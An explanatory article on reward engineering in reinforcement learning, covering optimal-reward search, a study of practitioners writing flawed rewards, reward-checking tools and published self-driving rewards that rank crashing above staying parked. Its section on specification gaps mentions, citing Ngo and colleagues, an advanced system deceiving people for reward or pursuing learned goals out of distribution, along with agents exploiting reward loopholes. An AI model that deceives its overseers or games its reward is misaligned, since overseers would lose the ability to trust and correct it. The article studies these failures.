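# Reward engineering in reinforcement learning: what it costs and why the resulting policies are hard to predict

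## Rewards, policies and what it means to predict a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated robot's workshop or a stretch of road. After each action the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates what it did. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try other actions to find out whether they would have earned more. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to manage energy storage.

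A few terms carry most of the theory. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the moves open to the agent there. The environment's rules fix how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action; mathematicians call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. A policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each situation. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

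$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below one that sets how quickly a reward loses weight with delay.

The field's usual toy problem is the grid world, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid world with a reward of +10 for reaching the goal cell and −1 for a step that ends anywhere else. If the agent arrives on its third step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10, or 6.2. If it takes a detour and arrives on the fifth step, the return is about 3.1. The policy that maximises the return takes the shortest route, even though the reward has no explicit term for speed, because every extra step adds another −1 and discounts the +10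 further.

Somebody has to write the reward function. Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner, which is part of their appeal to researchers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that answering emails and running a business come with neither. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) says that a person usually programs the function by hand. He concludes that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment needs a hand-written reward before the agent can start.

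The obvious reward function to write is the task metric, which the designer will use to judge the finished policy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward that matches the task metric exactly is often sparse. It might be 1 on success, with no other feedback along the way. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) compares this to a course whose only grade is the final exam, and also gives the example of a driverless car that is rewarded for avoiding accidents only at the end of the trip.

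Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained agent has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. In a task of twenty steps, with four possible actions at each step and only one of them right, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until the first success, every run scores zero, so the scores give the learning algorithm no basis for ranking one policy above another.

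Designers write dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps. For an agent that has to reach a target, a common choice is the negative squared distance between the agent and the target, so that each step closer raises the reward. Distance is a proxy for arrival that is easier to learn from, but it is sometimes a bad one. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* shows an agent under a reward of this kind that goes around a maze when its designer wanted it to go through. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between two extremes, rewards that are easy to optimise but badly aligned with what the designer meant and rewards that match the intent but give too little feedback for efficient training. Designers look for something workable in between by writing a reward, training a policy, watching what it does and revising the reward. Researchers jokingly call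 this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network.

Revising a reward quickly takes much more work as terms are added. Many rewards are weighted sums, with one term for the main task and others for things like smooth movement or staying out of certain areas, and the designer has to choose each weight. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, with one, two and then three constraints on behaviour. That makes 7, 49 and 343 combinations, and a fourth constraint would bring the count to 2,401. An expert can skip many of these, but the thesis concludes that the approach does not scale to more complex control problems.

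### Choosing a reward by the policy it trains

The loop of writing, training and revising has a precise form. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set it out with evolution in mind. Natural selection judges an animal by its offspring, but the animal learns from hunger, pain and pleasure, and their question was which inner rewards would serve an outer standard best. Their definition of the optimal reward is

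$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(h(r, E))\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $E$ is an environment drawn at random from those in which the agent should do well. $h(r, E)$ is the history of an agent that learns in $E$ from reward $r$ over its lifetime, and $F$ scores that history. Singh and his co-authors call $F$ the fitness function; for an engineer it is the task metric. The optimal reward is the one whose trained agent does best, on average, by the measure the designer cares about.

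The reward appears in this formula only through the history it produces, so scoring a candidate reward requires training an agent on it. Preferably, several agents are trained, because both the environment and the learning involve chance.

Their own experiment shows how much computation a search for a good reward can take, even for a small problem. The world was a grid of 36 cells with internal walls, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating switched off a "hungry" flag for one step, and each step with the flag off added one to fitness. Drinking did not add to fitness, but attempts to eat failed while a "thirsty" flag was on. Drinking switched that flag off, and it came back with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tested all 3,240 candidate rewards, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. They ran each candidate in repeated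 simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps under a range of learning settings. Even one lifetime per candidate would take 243 million steps.

The winning reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry only, 0.5 for neither and 1.0 for thirsty only. Few people would write this by hand, because it penalises thirst in a hungry agent although thirst is not part of the fitness measure, and it gives a fed agent more reward when it is thirsty than when it is not. Every reward that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. Fitness depended strongly on the size of that penalty, with a narrow peak at 0.04. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still led to low fitness, because they made drinking worth more than eating.

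This fits poorly with the best-known advice in the field. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto write that a goal should specify what we want to achieve, not how to achieve it. A penalty for thirst specifies how, because it amounts to a hint that the agent needs water to get food.

The two positions are compatible because Sutton and Barto's rule is about stating a task, while the thirst penalty is about helping an agent learn it in limited time. For a learner with unlimited time, the rule would be enough, since the algorithm in the grid experiment eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it has, but 75,000 steps is far too few for that. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally for letting the agent's reward differ from the designer's goal, since a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's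 limits. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by the same three researchers, adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, so the search no longer needs a separate lifetime to test each candidate. The designer must still supply the objective that guides the adjustment.

Sutton and Barto's rule still has some merit, because it guards against rewards like those that made the agent drink and neglect its food. A designer who could not test 3,240 candidates might well have picked one of those rewards. Also, when a reward function combines hints with goals, a reader can no longer tell from the function alone what its designer wanted.

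### Reward engineering as a safety problem

Daniel Dewey brought the term "reward engineering" into AI safety with a short paper at a 2014 AAAI symposium, *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. Dewey (2014) argued that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that bring about the behaviour we want becomes more important and more difficult. Early research could take the reward as given and work on better ways of maximising it, but Dewey thought this approach would stop working.

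Reward design gets harder as systems become more general because a system that can do more things has more ways to earn a reward, and the designer has to rank all of them correctly, including ones they never thought of. It matters more as systems become more autonomous because a person who checks in once a month can't catch a bad policy as early as one who approves every step. Both halves of the principle hold even if the machine is neither malicious nor especially clever. The argument depends on designers continuing to write rewards for ever wider tasks. If they find another way to specify what they want, the difficulty could shrink or move elsewhere.

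*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, cites Dewey's paper. A decade after that paper, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the claim that reward design becomes more important and more difficult as agents grow more autonomous. The Alignment Forum post *Reward Function Design* still asks which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. Outside AI safety, "reward engineering" usually means creating a reward function, as distinct from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning.

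### Specification risk, predictability and three gaps

A specification is anything the designer supplies to say what they want, such as a reward, a goal state, a set of tests or a person's comparisons between two video clips. Specification risk is the chance that what the designer specified differs from what they wanted in a way that changes behaviour. Many differences are harmless. For example, doubling every reward in the grid world doesn't change the best route.

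Predictability is how well someone who knows the specification and the training set-up can say beforehand what the policy will do in a new situation. Explaining the trained policy's behaviour after watching it does not count. A predictable policy need not be a good one, since a designer may know that a robot will cut a corner but have no better reward to offer. When specification risk is high and predictability is low, the designer learns of a mistake only when the policy makes it, after the training run has been paid for and possibly after the policy has been put into use.

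Between what a designer wants and what a policy does there are three places for things to go wrong.

One gap lies between the designer's intent and the written reward. The designer leaves something out or measures it badly, so the reward ranks some bad behaviour above some good behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) attribute this to designers checking that a reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind. The same reward can then lead to unwanted behaviour when the agent meets a new type of terrain. They propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the training scenarios. AI safety researchers call the fit between intent and reward outer alignment. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, defines it by the problem the designer poses, separately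 from the solution the agent learns.

Another gap lies between the written reward and the behaviour that maximises it. A reader can see the whole reward function and still not see which behaviour it favours. Suppose the designer of the earlier grid world adds 3 to every reward to avoid negative numbers. An ordinary step now earns 2 and the goal earns 13, which is still the largest reward. The three-step route has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 10.53, or 14.33. But the run ends at the goal, and an agent that never goes there collects 2 at every step for ever, which adds up to 20 with the same discount factor. The best policy is therefore to stay away from the goal. This calculation is easy for anyone who thinks to do it. In an environment with a physics simulator or other drivers, no such calculation is available, and the usual way to find the maximising behaviour is to run the training and look at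 the result.

The remaining gap is between the behaviour that would maximise the reward and the policy that training yields. Training stops early, leaves some behaviours untried, and covers only some of the situations the policy will later meet. A policy can therefore do well throughout training and pursue a different goal when conditions change. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) list this separately from reward-seeking. They write that an advanced system might deceive people to get more reward, or it might learn goals of its own that carry over to situations outside its training.

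In the hungry-thirsty grid, a small and well-measured example, one candidate reward was the most faithful that anyone could write. It gave a positive number for each step without hunger and zero for everything else. Going back and forth between water and food maximises this reward, as intended, but agents trained on it did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is the learning algorithm, which keeps a table of estimated returns that all start close to zero. Under a reward with negative values, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below zero, so the untried actions look better and the agent tries them. A reward that is never negative does not push the agent to try new actions in this way. To foresee the failure, a designer would have had to know the table's initial values.

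## Thirty practitioners write a reward for a small grid world

Singh and colleagues used a computer to search for good rewards in the hungry-thirsty grid. Booth and colleagues gave people a version of the same grid and watched them search by hand. The grid is small enough for a computer to work out the best policy for any reward. This let the researchers check whether a person's reward favoured the right behaviour, which nobody can do exactly for a robot arm or a car.

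The study began with a survey of 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the agent after training, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

The grid had 4 × 4 cells, with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. A run lasted 200 steps. The rules for hunger and thirst were the same as in the original, and the task metric was again the number of steps without hunger. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each state, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The task metric written as a reward is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. There were twelve possible arrangements of food and water. The arrangement was redrawn for each new agent, and the reward had to work for all twelve.

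Thirty people from four US research universities took part, including 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are settings the designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Each participant trained at least three agents while thinking aloud, then submitted their best combination. The researchers paid each participant $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten when the researchers retrained it.

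Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people tried just one. All but one (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric. They had some reason to add it, because shaping can speed up learning and the bonus depended on performance summed over all of training.

The researchers checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy directly from the environment's rules. For each participant, they ran it once with the submitted reward and discount factor and once with the plain metric, then compared how long the two policies kept the agent fed. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. So 16 people, or 53%, submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The first twelve participants had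 worked on a 6 × 6 grid, which the researchers shrank after watching them struggle. Eight of those twelve failed, but so did eight of the eighteen who had the smaller grid.

### A reward that works only when the food is near

Participant P23 wrote the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. It gives the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty and a small penalty for being both, which looks reasonable. Whether it produces an agent that eats depends on how far the food is from the water.

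A rough calculation shows why. Suppose thirst arrives exactly ten steps after each drink, the average delay, and ignore discounting and the end of the run. Suppose also that an agent is never thirsty while it stays at the water and keeps drinking. That agent is only hungry, so it earns 0.5 at every step.

The alternative is a full cycle. The agent walks $d$ steps to the food at 0.5 each, eats for the remaining $10 - d$ steps at 1.0 each, then walks $d$ steps back and takes one step to drink, all at −0.05. The average reward per step is

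$$\bar{r}(d) = \frac{0.5\,d + 1.0\,(10 - d) - 0.05\,(d + 1)}{d + 11}$$

On the 4 × 4 grid, the shortest route between food and water is 3 steps in the best case and 9 in the worst. At 3 steps, the cycle earns 8.3 over 14 steps, or 0.59 per step, which beats the 0.5 for staying at the water. At 9 steps, it earns 5.0 over 20 steps, or 0.25 per step, half the rate for staying. The longer walk leaves the agent only one step of eating before it is thirsty again, and then it walks nine steps back at a penalty. Staying at the water becomes the better choice when the route reaches five steps.

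Thirst actually arrives at random, and a sensible agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. Accounting for this changes the two averages to about 0.62 and 0.38, but their order stays the same. The researchers also calculated that when food and water are as far apart as possible, the best policy for P23's reward keeps the agent hungry and not thirsty. That policy cannot be the best under the plain metric, because waiting at the water earns nothing and any meal raises the score.

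A designer who tested P23's reward only on near placements would see the agent eat and drink as intended. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

The think-aloud recordings suggest where such rewards come from. The researchers labelled every statement in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. In one theme, found in the sessions of 83% of participants, people considered how good it was to be in each of the four states and gave each state a number to match.

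P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They also thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, so their full reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. These values are defensible as an opinion about single moments, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. An agent at the water can collect 0.3 at every step, while it loses a full point for each step it walks back thirsty from the food, so the best policy for P25's reward is to drink water indefinitely.

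Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, explained that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would rather collect rewards at the water than look for food, which is the flaw shown in the calculation above. Yet P23's own reward function gives 0.5 for that state, so knowing the principle evidently did not make it easy to apply, even to four numbers.

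Booth and colleagues name this habit as the main cause of the invalid rewards, based on their reading of the transcripts. The habit does not always lead to failure. Fourteen people submitted valid rewards and only about five did not rate states, so at least nine rated states and still wrote a valid reward. The researchers also cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, in which non-experts made the same mistake when they trained agents by giving rewards by hand.

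### Good for one algorithm, bad for another

A reward can encode the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm its designer happened to use. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data and fails on new data. Write $M(r, D)$ for the average task score of agents trained on reward $r$ in a set of learning set-ups $D$, where a set-up is an algorithm with its hyperparameters and an environment. A reward $r_1$ is overfitted to the set-ups $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

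$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

where $D$ is the wider range of set-ups that might come up.

To look for this, the researchers took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard neural-network algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C). Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. P20, for example, dropped a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per run under DDQN and submitted one that gave about 0.2.

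That test is fairly easy to fail. A clear win meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 training runs, or only four per run, and a person failed if this happened with just one of the three algorithms. When the researchers averaged over all three, 11 of 24 people had overfitted.

For the much larger computational experiments, the researchers built 5,196 rewards by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and removing rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the rewards by how long their agents stayed fed over the whole of training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Neural networks take longer to train, so the comparison between algorithms used 107 rewards that participants had written.

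They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| What changed | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
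| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that two rewards picked at random keep their order about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Some of this disorder is probably noise, since ten agents per reward is a small sample and many rewards may perform about equally well. But the most extreme reversals are real. The researchers retrained 1,000 agents on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] at each of two discount factors. At 0.99 the agents were fed for 2 to 10 steps per run, and at 0.8 for 43 to 51. The scores also cover all of training, so they reflect both how good the final policy is and how quickly the agent learns it. A reward with a low score might still lead to a good final policy.

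The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] held up better than most. It came first at a discount factor of 0.99, and in retests it did at least as well as the nominal winners at 0.8 and 0.5. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, so it does not depend on thirst and gives the agent no hint about water. The small penalty for hunger may help by pushing the agent to try new actions, as Singh and colleagues suggested. At the higher learning rate, however, another reward beat it comfortably.

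The unaltered metric [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, table-based agents trained on the same reward did very badly.

We can work out which behaviour a reward function favours by reading it, at least in a world this small. But we can predict very little about how well an agent trained on it will do unless we also know the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. If a designer later changes the algorithm, what they learned about the reward by trial and error may no longer hold.

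Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. This would also make comparisons between algorithms fairer. If researchers tune a reward with one algorithm and test another with it, the second may do worse only because the reward does not suit it. The same concern applies to automated reward search, where designers usually fix the reward first and then tune everything else.

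The researchers note that they studied only one task, with a known metric, whereas in many real problems the metric is itself hard to specify. They also note that their definition of overfitting treats the set-ups a person tries as independent, although someone who has just tried a reward with one algorithm will probably keep the algorithm and change a setting. Even so, the main finding is hard to attribute to an unusually difficult task, because there were only four numbers to choose and everyone knew the metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, still cites the study when it calls manual trial and error laborious and error-prone even for experts.

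### Checking a reward before training

One remedy is to show designers how a reward ranks whole runs, so that they do not have to add up the numbers in their heads. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and a computer ranks the same pairs by their return under the proposed reward. The coefficient is Kendall's tau again, in a form that allows for ties:

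$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. No agent has to be trained on the new reward.

Their example is a driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank that pair the other way. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

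Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient by choosing between pairs of rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid. The rewards were taken or adapted from ones people wrote in the earlier study. Participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. One complained that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The choice was easy by the standards of reward design, since both candidates were already written and the "expert" ranking of trajectories came from the task metric itself.

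A harder test came in January 2026 with *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026). Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, were asked to tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad between two flags. The reward has eight weights, for distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of the side and main engines (one weight each), crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of those pairs.

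After each change of weights, the five participants in the control group saw the return of both clips in every pair, so they could check whether the expert's preferred clip had the higher return. The other six saw the same returns plus the coefficient. No participant trained an agent while tuning. Afterwards the researchers trained agents on each final reward and tested them in 125 landings. The average success rate was 20% for the control group and 63% for the group that saw the coefficient, which also found the work less taxing.

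Most of the rewards either worked almost every time or never worked, which the averages don't show. In the control group, four people's rewards never produced a landing on the pad, and the fifth person's did so 99% of the time. In the other group, three rewards succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the other three succeeded 60%, 17% and 0% of the time. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test), but with so few people, one or two different outcomes would have changed the conclusion. The effect is also large for one extra number that summarises information both groups already had. The environment's default reward succeeded every time.

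The coefficient also didn't save much labour. People with it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose replacing this kind of tuning with a fixed procedure in which the designer lists the objectives, chooses measurable terms for them, then fits the weights by asking a person to compare hypothetical outcomes. Their case for it is theoretical so far.

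Weights that match a person's preferences can still train a poor policy. One participant in the coefficient group set seven weights to zero and gave 1,000 for a safe landing. This reward's coefficient was 0.73, among the highest in the study. But agents trained on it reached the pad only 17% of the time, possibly because the reward is so sparse.

Two other participants, one from each group, wrote nearly the same reward. Both chose −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing. One of them also subtracted 0.1 for each step of engine use and penalised tilt ten times as heavily. That reward had the higher coefficient, 0.68 against 0.62, but its agents never landed on the pad, while agents trained with the other reward landed there every time. The researchers did not test which difference mattered. The engine penalty is a plausible cause, because firing one engine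 for 100 steps cancels the reward for a safe landing.

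## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Unlike the hungry-thirsty grid, driving has no undisputed task metric, so a designer has to decide what a good drive is before writing a reward for it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for training self-driving cars. Most of those they could score give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway through a drive than to one that stays parked.

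Driving is hard to reduce to one number. A good drive reaches its destination quickly and without hitting anything, but it should also obey the law, save fuel, spare the vehicle, keep the passengers comfortable and do little harm to people outside the car. These outcomes are measured in different units, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Passengers, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators would weight them differently, and the right weights may vary by region. Knox and his co-authors found no established method for testing how well a reward function serves all these people. Most of a trip's value comes at its end, which tempts designers to add smaller rewards along the way to guide learning.

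Even progress is hard to measure. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway earns as much, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The researchers would much rather use the second taxi.

One of their suggestions is to express every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death, and in 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. The researchers did not know of anyone who had trained a car on such a reward.

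### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The review covered 19 papers, including every one the researchers found on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in depth. Only one of the ten gave its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions in full, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. They asked eight questions, which they call sanity checks, about the rewards.

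| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving as well as for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better than another, and the reward ranks them the other way |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts a higher chance of disaster than people do |
| Loopholes | Trained policies have a bad habit that the reward pays for |
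| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better |
| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, and failing one of the others is a reason to look closer. For example, a reward that has no term for passenger comfort may produce a car that brakes and accelerates violently. A reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs counts the same damage twice. All eight teams that described their design process to the researchers had used trial and error.

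Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping. Their reward functions rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping its distance from other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalised having the turn signal on. These habits are mostly sensible, but there are obvious situations where they are wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers that used shaping in the in-depth group discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping rewards from the goal.

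### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The check on preferences needs two drives that people would agree on how to rank. Knox and colleagues compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one where the car never leaves its parking place. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash had the higher return under seven of those nine.

The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can favour a car that crashes over one that stays parked. As the researchers describe it, the reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and subtracts 2 if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane. It subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage, which a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane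 gets about 501 (500 + 3 − 2), while a parked car gets 0.

Of the seven rewards that failed, six were for ordinary driving and one was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less. All seven used shaping, unlike the two that passed. But the CARLA reward would fail even without its lane penalty, because it gives far more for half a trip's progress than it subtracts for a crash.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

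The two rewards that passed might still encourage too much risk. To check, the researchers added a successful trip and asked what chance of success would make driving worth exactly as much as staying parked. They call this chance the indifference point.

One of the two comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car that refuses to go waits out the 20-second limit. Without discounting, the three returns are:

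- for a successful crossing, 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- for staying put, 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- for a crash halfway, 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and staying put are worth the same when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

This reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one in six crossings. At the indifference point, the car completes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, crossings per crash. Adding half a crossing for the one that ends in the crash, and multiplying by 0.02 km per crossing, gives 0.11 km per collision.

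The other reward that passed has its indifference point at 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, the researchers took the crash rate of US drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for drunkenness. They estimated that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still be acceptable under even the stricter reward. This implies that the teenager would drive very roughly 2,000 km per collision.

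Comparing distances is a somewhat unfair test of the intersection reward, since intersections are among the more dangerous places on the road, but one crash in six crossings is still far too many. The result also depends on the time limit, which is set outside the reward function. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit when the view was blocked. The penalty for waiting then rises from 1 to 3, and by the same calculation driving is worthwhile up to about one crash in three crossings, so the car may take more risks when it can see less.

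With the 20-second limit, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 for this reward to require even a drunk teenager's level of safety. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a penalty that large could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues say designers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. In lecture slides, Knox also warns about clipping, which limits each reward to a fixed range. Clipping could make a collision penalty of a million no larger than the reward for arriving.

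An indifference point measures the worst driving a reward tolerates, and a trained car may drive much better. Isele's reward is far higher for a safe crossing than for a crash, so a skilled agent will avoid crashing. The tolerance matters when poor training or terrible weather keeps the agent from driving safely. The best policy under this reward may then be to set off, even though a sensible person would stay at home.

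### Whether a suitable reward always exists

Changing the numbers in each of the seven rewards would correct its ranking of the crash and the parked car. It is less obvious that every task has a reward that captures it. Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that anything we mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives.

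Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of this idea. Nearly all rewards used in practice are Markov, meaning they depend only on the present step. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that under each definition some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. One such task requires an agent in a grid world to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

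A road with two stretches shows the difficulty, in a variant of another of their examples. On each stretch the car can keep left or keep right. Either side is fine, but it has to be the same side on both. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right on the first stretch, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ the rewards on the second. Whatever the four numbers are,

$$(L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2) = (L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2)$$

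The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds up those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are always equal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks $L_2$ and $R_2$ by the same factor.

The problem disappears if the state also records which side the car used on the first stretch, because the designer can then reward the car for staying on that side. Whether a task has a suitable reward can therefore depend on how the state is described.

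Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or determines that none exists. It needs the environment's exact rules and a statement of which policies are acceptable, and nobody has either for city traffic. They also prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The hungry-thirsty grid is different, because a more careful designer could have written a reward that worked in every layout.

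Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and they let the discount factor vary from step to step. Under their assumptions, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

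- Completeness: any two options can be compared, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: if you prefer one drive to another, you still do when both have the same chance of being replaced by some third drive.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

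Continuity guarantees that an indifference point exists. A person who would refuse even a tiny risk of a crash in order to arrive violates this condition, so no finite collision penalty represents their preferences.

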